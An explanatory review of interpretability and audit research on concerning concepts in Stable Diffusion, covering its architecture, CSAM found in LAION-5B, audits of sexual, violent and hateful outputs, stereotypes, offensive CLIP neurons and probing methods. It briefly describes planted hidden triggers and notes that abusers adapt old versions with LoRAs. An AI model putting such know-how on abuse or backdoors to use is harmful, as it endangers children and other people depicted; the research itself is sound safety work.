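# What interpretability research has found about concerning concepts inside Stable Diffusion

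## How Stable Diffusion works and what it means for a concept to be inside it

Stable Diffusion is a family of neural networks that turn a written description into an image. Its developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine what a network computes, so anyone can download, run, alter and inspect a copy. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their results, have used that access to look for material that people find concerning: nudity, gore, racial and gender stereotypes, and copies of real photographs. They have found internal representations of all of these, and in many cases altering the representation changes the image. Almost all the harm they have documented comes through the images the model makes, and nobody has shown the model pursuing an aim of its own.

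*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. After training, it can start from pure noise and remove it little by little until a picture remains. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest of them took 150 to 1,000 days of processor time. Rombach and colleagues compressed each picture first and ran the diffusion on the compressed version, called the latent.

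### From a prompt to a picture

When Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives the prompt "a portrait of a doctor", its text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Version 1's text encoder comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The standard practice is to train only the denoiser from scratch and keep the text encoder and the image compressor frozen (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*). So any information in the vector for "doctor" about how doctors look came from CLIP's training pictures, before anyone trained Stable Diffusion.

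Next the software draws a grid of random numbers, called the starting latent, which does not yet depict a doctor. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the grid is 64 by 64 with four numbers at each position, or 16,384 numbers compared with the picture's 786,432. A seed number fixes the random draw, so the same seed, prompt and settings produce the same picture again. This repeatability makes controlled experiments possible.

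The denoiser then estimates which part of the latent is noise. In version 1 the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the grid layer by layer and expands it again. The numbers it computes at each layer are its activations. Its skill comes from practice on captioned pictures: the developers compress a picture into a latent, mix in a known amount of noise, and adjust the weights to make the network's guess about that noise more accurate. The quantity they minimise is

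$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\;\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\;\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is a training picture, $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is its latent and $y$ is its caption. The noise $\epsilon$ comes from a normal distribution, the timestep $t$ sets the amount of noise, and $z_t$ is the noisy latent. The text encoder is $\tau_\theta$, the denoiser is $\epsilon_\theta$, and $\theta$ is the weights. The double bars with the small 2s give the sum of the squared differences between the real and predicted noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures, captions, noise draws and timesteps. Although the formula has no term for concepts such as doctors, women or blood, the network learns them because they help it predict the noise. For example, a network that can tell a stethoscope from a scarf under heavy noise makes smaller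 errors.

The prompt reaches the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, each of which computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\quad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\;\; K = W_K\,\tau_\theta(y),\;\; V = W_V\,\tau_\theta(y)$$

The matrix $\varphi(z_t)$ holds the layer's current activations, one row for each position in the image, and $\tau_\theta(y)$ holds the prompt's vectors, one row for each token. Three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, convert these into queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$. The product $QK^T$ (where $T$ swaps rows and columns) scores every pairing of image position and token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax function turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each position then receives a mixture of the values,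 weighted accordingly. A patch of the latent where a white coat is forming might take most of its mixture from "doctor", while a patch of background might take very little from that token.

The sampler runs the denoiser repeatedly, typically for a few dozen steps, and subtracts some of the estimated noise each time. Most samplers also use guidance, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. For the later version 1 checkpoints, the developers left out the caption in a tenth of the training examples, so the network also learned to denoise without one. During generation, the software estimates the noise both with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. After the last step, the image decoder expands the latent into pixels.

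The prompt didn't specify the doctor's sex, age or skin colour, but the finished portrait shows all three. The text vectors, the starting noise and the denoiser's weights together determined them, and much of the research on stereotypes investigates how much each contributes.

### The versions and which are still in use

Stable Diffusion is a series of models whose parts changed between versions, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the U-Net about threefold and added a second text encoder. Version 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and changed the training target. A noisy latent in version 3 lies on the straight line $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$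 between the clean latent $x_0$ and the noise $\epsilon$, and the network learns to predict the direction of that line, $\epsilon - x_0$.

The change of denoiser matters more for interpretability than the change of target. In a U-Net, the image activations take in the prompt's vectors, which stay as the text encoder produced them. In version 3, the text and image tokens share one attention computation and update each other at every layer. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new denoiser lacks two places where researchers had done much of their work: the separate cross-attention layers and h-space, the narrowest layer of the U-Net.

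The training data also changed between versions. The version 1 model card, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion*, lists subsets of LAION-5B, a public collection of web images and captions, that were selected for size, attractiveness and absence of watermarks, but it lists no filter for sexual content. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* says the version 2 data was filtered with an automatic detector, using a strict cut-off of 0.1 on its score for unsafe images. Microsoft's catalogue entry for version 2.1 records further training with the cut-off relaxed to 0.98, which lets nearly everything through. Podell and colleagues describe XL's data only as an internal dataset, so outsiders cannot check what was in it. Stability AI's safety statement, *Stable Safety*, promises robust filters for versions that the company develops exclusively, which leaves room for exceptions.

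Version 3.5 came out in October 2024. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* presents it as a base for others to customise. *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*, the hosting company Replicate's copy of the model card, lists the model's encoders and describes its data in one line.

| Version | Text encoder | Denoiser | Training data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | CLIP ViT-L | U-Net, 860 million weights | LAION subsets, no listed filter for sexual content | Podell and colleagues; Hugging Face |
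| 2.x | OpenCLIP ViT-H | U-Net, 865 million | LAION-5B subset, filtered for explicit images | Podell and colleagues; Stability AI |
| XL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | U-Net, 2.6 billion | Internal dataset | Podell and colleagues |
| 3 | CLIP and T5 | Transformer, up to 8 billion | Filtered for sexual content, low aesthetic scores and duplicates | Esser and colleagues |
| 3.5 | Two CLIP models and T5-xxl | Transformer, 2.5 billion (Medium) or 8.1 billion (Large) | Synthetic and filtered public data | Stability AI; Replicate |

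People still use the early versions of Stable Diffusion, partly because of LoRA (low-rank adaptation). This method specialises a model by leaving its original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra weights that the software adds to them. The extra weights are stored in a small file that people can share separately from the model and switch on or off.

According to the University of Virginia's *Image Generation Guide*, a spring 2026 course guide, version 1.5 has the largest collection of such add-ons and fine-tuned variants ever built. It is also still a standard model for research. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, uses it as the base model in most of its experiments.

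Abusers also still use the older versions. *Monet* (2026), a census of openly shared image models tailored for harmful services, identified 23,947 of them, nearly all LoRAs. Of the 22,135 whose makers named a base model, 4,812 used version 1 or 2, and another 12,696 used Illustrious or Pony, two descendants of XL. Image LoRAs in general are more often built on FLUX, a newer family of image generators. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) covers 63,288 LoRAs from one large hosting platform, of which 68.7 per cent adapt FLUX and 18.5 per cent adapt XL or its descendants. The two collections come from different sites, so the gap does not prove that abusers prefer Stable Diffusion, but the *Monet* counts show that findings about the old versions still concern models in use.

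### Reading a concept, changing it and finding where it is stored

Creţu and colleagues define a concept as a yes-or-no property together with a function that labels an image True if it depicts something with that property, and False otherwise. "Child", for instance, is the property of being a person under 18. The definition fits nudity or blood well enough, though people will disagree about borderline cases. It fits stereotypes less well because they are patterns across many images. Ninety-five male doctors in a hundred portraits may be a stereotype, for example. The definition also fits memorised photographs less well, because recognising one requires comparing the output with the training data.

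When a paper reports that such a concept is "in" the model, it may be making any of three claims. The first is that the activations carry information about the concept, so an observer can detect the concept from them. The second is that changing the activations changes the concept in the picture. The third, and most ambitious, is that the weights store the concept at a particular place. These claims need different evidence, and a good deal of confusion comes from presenting evidence for one as evidence for another.

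Researchers can test whether a concept is readable from the denoiser's activations by training a probe, a small model that uses the activations halfway through generation to predict, for example, whether a portrait of a doctor will show a woman. The probe has to succeed on portraits outside its training set. It also has to beat a guess made without the activations, or it may only have learned that most doctors in these pictures are men. For visible attributes, its predictions should also be compared with what a person could already see in the half-finished image.

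Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, ran all these controls on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They used about 2.5 million question-and-answer pairs to train a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from activations at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. They then tested it with 6,000 questions about 1,000 new generations. Half the questions concerned details in the prompt, and half concerned details the prompt had left open, such as the colour of a letter A. The trained model did better than a version without activations, a version with activations shuffled between questions, and a vision model that looked at the partly denoised image. Its lead over the vision model was especially large at step 6, when many details were still blurred. It could already identify layout, lighting and viewpoint at that step, while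 its accuracy on textures, clothing and hair rose considerably at later steps. These results are strong evidence that information about the finished picture can be read from the activations, though they mostly concern everyday visual properties.

The activations could still contain information that the rest of the network ignores. To show that a representation matters, a researcher has to run the same prompt and seed twice, alter the activations in one run, and compare the pictures. An equally large change in a random direction should not have the same effect, and the rest of the picture should stay roughly the same. In a common variant, the researcher uses a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few learned features, then turns a single feature up or down.

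Yamamoto and colleagues used a less direct method. They trained a LoRA on the denoiser until their reader produced the output they wanted, then checked whether the picture had changed to match. When they tightly limited the overall change to the image, this worked in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for Concept Sliders, an existing steering method. Under the loosest limit, the figures were 81 and 76 per cent. Because the LoRA changes the weights, the experiment does not test activations alone, but it does link what the reader detects to what appears in the picture.

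A successful intervention doesn't show where the concept is stored. Adding "female" before "doctor" in the prompt also changes the portrait, but it doesn't show where the model represents gender. Researchers use causal tracing to narrow down the location. In their version, Chen and colleagues run two prompts from the same seed, copy a single layer's output from the first run into the second, and measure how much closer the second image gets to the first. Repeating this for every layer shows which layers have the most influence. Yamamoto and colleagues similarly rank the denoiser's components by their estimated contribution to an attribute, then intervene on the highest-ranked ones.

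Showing that a layer influences a concept doesn't show that the layer stores it, because the layer may only be passing along what the text encoder supplied. To show storage, researchers need to edit the weights at the proposed location and find that the concept changes across many different prompts while unrelated concepts stay the same. An edit of the same size elsewhere must fail to do this. If a rephrased prompt brings the concept back, the edit blocked only one path to it, and the weights still hold it somewhere. A concept may also have no single location, in which case the search should produce a list of the parts that contribute to it.

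### Which concepts count as concerning

The same representation of nudity can serve an artist drawing from life, a pornographer, or a safety filter that has to recognise nudity to block it, so the representation is not harmful in itself. It makes more sense to sort concepts by the harm at issue. The version 2 model card lists misuses that can serve as a starting point: demeaning or stereotyped portrayals, sexual content shown to people who have not consented to see it, egregious gore, impersonation, disinformation, and copyright infringement. The card also warns that the model "mirrors and exacerbates biases" whatever the prompt.

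Most of the concerning concepts researchers have studied fall into five categories. Sexual and violent content harms people who do not want to see it and people whose likeness is used without permission. Stereotypes harm groups of people through patterns across many pictures. Privacy and copying become concerns when the model reproduces a real person's photograph or an artist's work. Planted behaviour, which the model card does not mention, is behaviour that a third party builds into the weights after the original training.

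Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) needs its own category, partly because the law treats it separately. United States law defines it as any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. Creţu and colleagues split that definition into two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, and note that a model may combine them without any abusive images in its training data. CSAM also needs its own category because an inspector who looked only for a ready-made representation of abuse could find nothing in a model capable of producing it. Creţu and colleagues also report that version 1 of Stable Diffusion is popular for making such material, and that adapting a model with LoRA typically takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor.

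### What would count as harm beyond the images

All these harms normally arrive as a picture on a screen. Four kinds of finding would show something further.

One is the disclosure of private data. A prompt that reproduces a recognisable photograph of a real person violates privacy, but through an image. The further claim is that someone can learn about a person from the weights or activations alone, for example that her photographs were in the training set. Evidence for this would be a method that distinguishes her, more often than chance, from comparable people whose photographs were not in the set.

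A hidden trigger is a word or symbol that sets off behaviour the user did not ask for. The model usually still produces a picture, but control has passed from the user to whoever planted the trigger. Showing this requires running both the altered model and a clean copy, each with and without the trigger. The behaviour should appear only when the altered model is given the trigger.

The model's features could also cause harm when they are reused for another task. Podell and colleagues mention work that builds on Stable Diffusion for 3D classification, music generation and reconstructing images from brain scans. A classifier that uses the denoiser's activations might, for example, make more mistakes about people with dark skin. To blame the representation, a researcher would have to measure this gap in errors and show that it shrinks when she alters the representation, because unbalanced data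 for the new task could produce the same gap.

It would be hardest to show that the model pursues an aim. Stable Diffusion's denoiser runs for a set number of steps, outputs a latent and retains nothing for the next prompt, and it was originally trained to denoise accurately. As far as these facts show, a representation of violence in the network is information about what violent pictures look like. Evidence of an aim would be behaviour that reaches the same outcome another way when the usual one is blocked, together with an internal state whose removal stops that behaviour.

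## Audits of the training data and of generated images

Researchers can learn a good deal about the concepts in Stable Diffusion without examining the network's internals. They can search the training data to see what the model could have learned, or generate thousands of images and count what appears in them. They have done both for the early versions, which were trained on data from the public LAION-5B dataset. The developers kept most of the later training data private, so audits of those versions rely almost entirely on generated images.

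### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion web addresses of images, each with a caption and some automatic scores, including an estimate of how likely the image is to be explicit. Anyone training a model on it has to download the images first. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, tried to measure how many of those images were CSAM. His team at the Stanford Internet Observatory could not inspect the images by eye, because United States law does not allow most institutions to view such material, even for research.

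The team instead used hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from images. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images. Thiel described the procedure in Hendrix's interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). The team started with the entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as most explicit and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each picture, computes its hash and compares it with the listed ones. PhotoDNA uses perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view the images, then checked the matches and removed false ones.

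The team used confirmed matches to find more. CLIP converts a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. For each confirmed image, the team found the images with the closest embeddings and sent those to PhotoDNA as well. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the counts for one segment of the dataset's multilingual part. PhotoDNA first matched 27 entries. Searching for similar images produced 2,773 new candidates, of which about 1,954 were still online, and these yielded 88 more matches. Only 43 of the 88 were distinct images, and some appeared as many as eight times. The duplicates matter because a model is more likely to reproduce a picture that appears repeatedly in its training data.

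Hash lists can't detect an abuse image that nobody has reported yet, so the team also ran a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and passed its highest-scoring images to the Canadian centre. Finally, they compared exact hashes in LAION's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the United States clearinghouse for such reports. An exact hash no longer matches after any edit to the file, but the comparison works for images that have since gone offline.

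The team went through more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reported that the team found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel considered this a significant undercount because the hash lists were incomplete and about 30 per cent of the addresses the team checked no longer worked. He told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number could be two to five times as high.

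LAION withdrew the dataset at once and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared its records with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, plus Thiel's own list, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. LAION presents 2,236 as a strict upper bound, arguing that more than half of the links were probably dead by the time of Thiel's study.

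That bound applies only to material that the partner organisations had catalogued by July 2024, and part of Thiel's estimated shortfall consists of images missing from the catalogues. Dead links also matter to what Stable Diffusion learned, because an address that failed in late 2023 may have worked when the developers downloaded their training images. In LAION's breakdown, 788 of the hashes Thiel supplied matched entries in the English-language part of the dataset. Version 1 began its training on all of that part, so its training data probably included at least hundreds of suspected images out of 2.3 billion.

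Stability AI disputed how far the finding applied to its products. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the company had trained its models on a filtered subset and that Runway, another company, had released version 1.5. Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from public download in August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

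In a passage that 404 Media quotes, Thiel attributes much of the model's ability to depict child sexual abuse to its combining two things it learned separately, children and sexual activity. He adds that the abuse images in the training data probably have some influence too. Searching the data can't show how much; that would require comparing models trained with and without those images. The dataset contained far more legal sexual material than abuse images. For the stricter of its two cleaned releases, LAION removed 176 million entries, about 3 per cent of the dataset, most of them because a classifier had scored them as probably explicit.

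### From the data to the pictures

Most audits examine either the training data or the generated images, but Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, traced an association between Japan and nudity through both. They searched LAION's English-language data for the 100 images whose CLIP embeddings were closest to the phrase "japanese body" and found explicit nudity in 90 per cent of them, compared with an average of 22 per cent across 50 countries. They then generated 100 images per country with Stable Diffusion from the same kind of phrase, using the same seeds and settings for every country. The automatic detector NudeNet found exposed genitals in more than 75 per cent of the images for Japan, compared with an average of 35 per cent.

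The phrase is deliberately ambiguous. It could also produce a chart of average heights, and for some countries the model did draw lightly dressed people like those in such a chart. The excess for Japan therefore shows an association between a nationality and nudity that the prompt did not request. The match with the training data suggests where the association came from, but doesn't prove that the denoiser learned it from those pictures. Version 1 uses CLIP as its text encoder, and Schramowski and colleagues also used CLIP to search the data, so an association inside CLIP could have biased both results in the same direction. When they repeated the test on version 2.0, which has a different text encoder and filtered training data, the association was weaker but still present.

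Many audits of this kind depend on NudeNet. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported finding abuse images in the NudeNet dataset and compared the discovery with the one in LAION-5B.

### Sexual, violent and hateful pictures

Schramowski and colleagues also assembled I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which became a standard set of test prompts. They chose seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They searched Lexica, a website that collects Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, for 26 related keywords and kept up to 250 prompts per keyword. After removing duplicates, they had 4,703 prompts. The team tested the model without the explicit-image filter that came with early versions of Stable Diffusion. That filter is a separate classifier that checks the finished picture, so its results don't show what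 the generator has learned.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten pictures per prompt, and NudeNet and a broader classifier called Q16 labelled them. Thirty-nine per cent of the pictures were flagged by at least one of the two classifiers.

| I2P category | Share of version 1.4's pictures flagged |
|---|---|
| Shocking images | 52 per cent |
| Violence | 43 per cent |
| Hate | 40 per cent |
| Self-harm | 40 per cent |
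| Sexual content | 35 per cent |
| Harassment | 34 per cent |
| Illegal activity | 34 per cent |

Schramowski and colleagues estimate the classifiers' false positive rate at roughly 9 per cent, which would lower the overall figure to about a third if the classifiers missed nothing. An ordinary user would also see a different rate, because Lexica's search compares keywords with pictures, so the team was selecting prompts that had already produced a picture resembling a keyword such as "violence".

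A standard text classifier rated only 1.5 per cent of the prompts as toxic, and many with low toxicity scores still produced inappropriate pictures most of the time. A user could therefore get such content without asking for it, and a filter that blocks rude words in prompts would miss nearly all of these cases.

Hateful images are harder to judge automatically because their meaning often depends on a symbol or a familiar meme. In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) studied this problem along with sexual, violent, disturbing and political images. Their prompts included 404 from Lexica and 500 derived from toxic posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board. In a separate experiment, they used DreamBooth, a method that teaches a model a new subject from example pictures, to make versions of hateful memes aimed at particular people or communities. They found that 24 per cent of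 these pictures combined recognisable features of the meme with the target, and were comparable to variants that people had circulated online. This is good evidence that someone can adapt the model for harassment, but weaker evidence about what the original weights contain, because the researchers used DreamBooth to teach it the memes.

*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) tested official models and fine-tuned ones from Civitai, a site where users share them, on a set of mostly harmful prompts. A picture counted as safe if it stayed below the thresholds of several automatic filters. On average, 35.5 per cent of a model's pictures passed. Version 3 did best, at 55.13 per cent, and a fine-tuned model called Epic Realism did worst, at 18.38 per cent. Given the gap between official and customised models, an audit of a base model may understate the unsafe output of the models people actually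 use.

### Stereotypes

Auditors test for stereotypes by leaving a person's sex or race out of the prompt and counting how often each appears in the images. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues did this with more than 96,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and found an excess of white and masculine-looking figures. They also point out that a generated figure, unlike a person in a photograph, has no actual gender or ethnicity, so the counts depend on how people or software read its face.

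*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) summarises several early studies. Cho and colleagues gave occupation prompts to the image generators Stable Diffusion and minDALL-E, and found that Stable Diffusion's images skewed more heavily towards a particular gender or skin tone. Bianchi and colleagues found racial, ethnic, gender and class stereotypes in images generated from simple, neutral prompts, and observed that the model sometimes amplified them. The paper also mentions associations between certain groups and poverty, malnourishment or subordination. Counting how often each group appears would not detect these associations, since a model could show every group equally often and still show some of them mainly as poor.

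The 2024 comparison of official and customised models found that violent pictures, especially of gangs, disproportionately showed Black people. A nudity or gore detector would label each of these pictures only as unsafe and miss the racial pattern.

Newer models represent men and women more evenly. *BiasIG* (2026) compares eight models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and three faster variants of XL. When the prompt left sex open, all the models except version 1.5 showed men and women in fairly balanced numbers, but race remained heavily skewed. In scenes with several people, the models still tended to fall back on stereotypes even though the prompt specified who was who. The comparison doesn't include Stable Diffusion 3 or 3.5, so the results can't be extended to those transformer-based versions.

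Showing that a model amplifies the bias in its data requires a baseline, such as the share of women among the training pictures of lawyers. Such a baseline is hard to estimate for LAION-5B because its captions are worded very differently from the prompts people type. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) cites this mismatch as a reason not to estimate one for that dataset.

### Version 3.5

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, audited Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster variant, Large Turbo, alongside five multimodal language models that can generate images. They switched off all outside filters, collected 1,184 prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures (some of them from I2P and *Unsafe Diffusion*), and generated ten pictures per prompt with each model. They labelled the pictures with OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic content classifier, which they chose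 after a trial on 400 pictures. In that trial, it agreed with human judges 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 59.0 per cent for the filter that shipped with Stable Diffusion.

On 30 long, descriptive prompts, the classifier flagged 28.0 per cent of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20.0 per cent of those from Large Turbo. The rates for the language models ranged from 30.0 to 61.3 per cent. Version 3.5's lower rates do not by themselves show that it had learned less about sex and violence, or that filtering its training data had worked.

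But many of the pictures were damaged, with black patches, unrecognisable shapes, or garbled text in place of a scene. To find out why, Leng and colleagues took 50 of the 4chan prompts and wrote a harmless counterpart for each. Large produced damaged pictures for 80.0 per cent of the unsafe prompts and 75.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Large Turbo did so for 66.0 and 66.5 per cent respectively. The similar rates suggest that convoluted phrasing confused the models, regardless of subject. The classifier had labelled almost all of the damaged pictures as safe.

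The team showed the same thing more clearly by translating the 30 long prompts into Chinese. Both versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored zero on the translations, even though their scores on the English originals had shown that they could make such pictures.

The measured rates also depend on the classifier. A second classifier raised the rates for the long English prompts to 38.3 per cent for Large and 33.7 per cent for Large Turbo. On 220 prompts from I2P, it flagged 10.7 per cent of Large's pictures. An improvement on version 1.4, whose rate was 39 per cent, is plausible, but the prompts and classifiers differ too much for a meaningful comparison of the two figures.

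### Reports of AI-generated abuse material

In the United States and several other places, auditors cannot lawfully test a model for CSAM by generating images, because trying to generate the material is illegal whatever the purpose and whether or not the attempt succeeds (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation without Generation*). Evidence about such outputs therefore has to come from material that abusers make and other people report.

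*Generative ML and CSAM*, a 2023 report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, described people already using open image generators to produce CSAM. NCMEC received 4,700 reports of AI-generated CSAM that year and 67,000 in 2024, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues. These totals cover every generator, so they don't measure Stable Diffusion's share. Better detection may explain part of the fourteenfold rise, but probably not all of it.

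Individual cases tie the harm more closely to Stable Diffusion. At the end of 2023, Thiel told Hendrix about at least five recent incidents in which people had used models apparently derived from it to make explicit pictures of real schoolchildren. In some cases, classmates had made the pictures. The models needed only an ordinary photograph of the child and a general ability to depict naked bodies, not an abuse image of that child.

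### Why counting pictures cannot locate a concept

An audit of outputs examines only prompts and finished pictures, so it can't show which part of the model caused a problem. In the case of the nude pictures for "japanese body", the text encoder might place "japanese" close to words for nudity, so that the denoiser receives a sexual prompt the user didn't write. Or the text vectors might be neutral, and the denoiser might add the nudity because of the pictures it trained on. Both could also happen at once. The finished pictures would look the same in all three cases, but a developer would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

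Some of the bias an audit measures may come from the sampler settings rather than the model's weights. *How I Met Your Bias* examines how these settings affect the gender balance in version 2.1's pictures of lawyers. If they do shift the balance, two auditors could report different amounts of bias for the same model. A low count of images showing a concept is even harder to interpret, because the model may lack the concept or may have misread the prompt, as version 3.5 did in Chinese.

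Counting also can't show how the network represents a concept. A single direction in the activations might represent nudity, or many scattered weights might each contribute a little. To find out, researchers have to read the activations and then change them. The ratings below therefore cover only whether the model has learned each concept.

| Concept | Evidence from training data | Evidence from pictures | Strength of evidence |
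|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sex | Millions of probably explicit entries in LAION-5B (LAION) | 35 per cent of version 1.4's pictures flagged for sexual I2P prompts (Schramowski and colleagues); version 3.5 also produces unsafe pictures (Leng and colleagues) | Strong |
| Violence and shocking scenes | No count in these audits | 43 and 52 per cent flagged for version 1.4 (Schramowski and colleagues) | Strong, though the classifier overcounts |
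| Hateful images | No count in these audits | 40 per cent flagged for version 1.4; hateful memes after extra training (Qu and colleagues) | Moderate, because the labels are unreliable and the memes came from added training |
| Nudity linked to nationality | 90 per cent of the closest images for "japanese body" | More than 75 per cent of pictures for Japan, against an average of 35 (Schramowski and colleagues) | Strong for version 1.4 |
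| Gender and racial stereotypes | No reliable baseline | Excess of white and masculine figures in versions 1.4 and 2 (Luccioni and colleagues); racial skew in XL (*BiasIG*) | Strong up to XL, untested here for 3.5 |
| CSAM | 1,008 confirmed instances in LAION-5B (404 Media) | No lawful test; reports and individual cases (Suriyakumar and colleagues; Hendrix) | Strong that the data contained it and that abusers can produce it; weak on how much the one caused the other |

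## Reading concepts from the text encoder and the denoiser

To find out whether the text encoder or the denoiser added the nudity to the "japanese body" pictures, researchers have to look at what each part computes. Several groups have done this without altering the model's weights. They mostly studied everyday things such as animals, colours and furniture, though two of the studies found associations that many people would find offensive. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability research on image generators as fragmented, with studies that often target a single component. The studies also cover different versions of Stable Diffusion, from 1.4 to 3.5, so together their results don't give an account of any one model.

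### Offensive associations in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), published the year before Stable Diffusion came out, examined individual neurons in CLIP. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes from the input. To find out what a neuron responds to, the team collected the pictures that activated it most strongly, computed artificial images that activated it even more, and showed the network pictures of printed English words. They sampled 50 neurons from the layer they studied and judged 76 per cent of them interpretable. Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated themes.

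Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responded to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check whether the association went beyond one neuron, they compared the whole layer's activations for different words, after subtracting the average over 10,000 English words. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. "Muslims" scored 0.52 with "Terrorist", the highest value they saw for any word that didn't contain "terror". They also found a neuron that linked illegal immigration with Latin America, one for pornography, and one that responded to both hate speech and sexual content. OpenAI's summary, *multimodal neurons*, also describes a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

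These neurons come from the image side of a CLIP model called RN50-x4, not from Stable Diffusion's generator. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from the text side of a different CLIP model, ViT-L. OpenAI trained both models to match pictures with captions, so similar associations in the text encoder are plausible, but researchers would have to check. A neuron for an offensive theme is also weak evidence of prejudice by itself. Goh and colleagues point out that the hate speech neuron might help CLIP match a hateful picture with a caption that refutes it.

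Their work also shows how easily an inspector could miss a concept. One neuron responded most strongly to East African flags and country names, so a person who checked only its top examples would have taken it for a geography neuron. The team labelled more than 400 pictures across the neuron's whole range and found that its moderate activations, which are much more common, mostly related to ethnicity. A concept may also have no neuron of its own. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron, presumably because the information was spread across many neurons.

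### Drawing pictures from the middle of the text encoder

The text encoder of version 2.1 has 24 layers, and the denoiser normally receives only the output of the last one. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, gave the denoiser the output of an earlier layer instead and looked at what it drew:

$$I_l = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{ln}_f(h^l)\big)$$

$h^l$ is the output of layer $l$, $\mathrm{ln}_f$ is the rescaling that the encoder applies after its last layer, and $\mathrm{Diff}$ is the rest of the image generator. The team generated images from every fourth layer, using four seeds per prompt. Human annotators and the vision model GPT-4V answered about 66,560 questions about what the images showed. The team ran the same experiments on DeepFloyd, an image generator with a T5 text encoder, and most of the detailed results are for that model.

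Simple prompts produced matching pictures at earlier layers than complicated ones. In DeepFloyd, a single object usually appeared between layers 4 and 16, an object in the right colour between layers 16 and 20, and two objects in their right colours only after layer 20. Early layers often produced the right objects without the right relation between them, such as a cake decorated with a cloud for "a cake on a cloud". In a test with the names of 30 celebrities, the pictures first showed a general human figure, and a recognisable face appeared only in the final layers.

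With Stable Diffusion's encoder, the first noun in the prompt tended to appear first in the pictures, whatever its grammatical role, whereas DeepFloyd's was more sensitive to grammar. Rare animals also emerged less gradually than with DeepFloyd's, and the first meaningful picture already looked much like the final animal.

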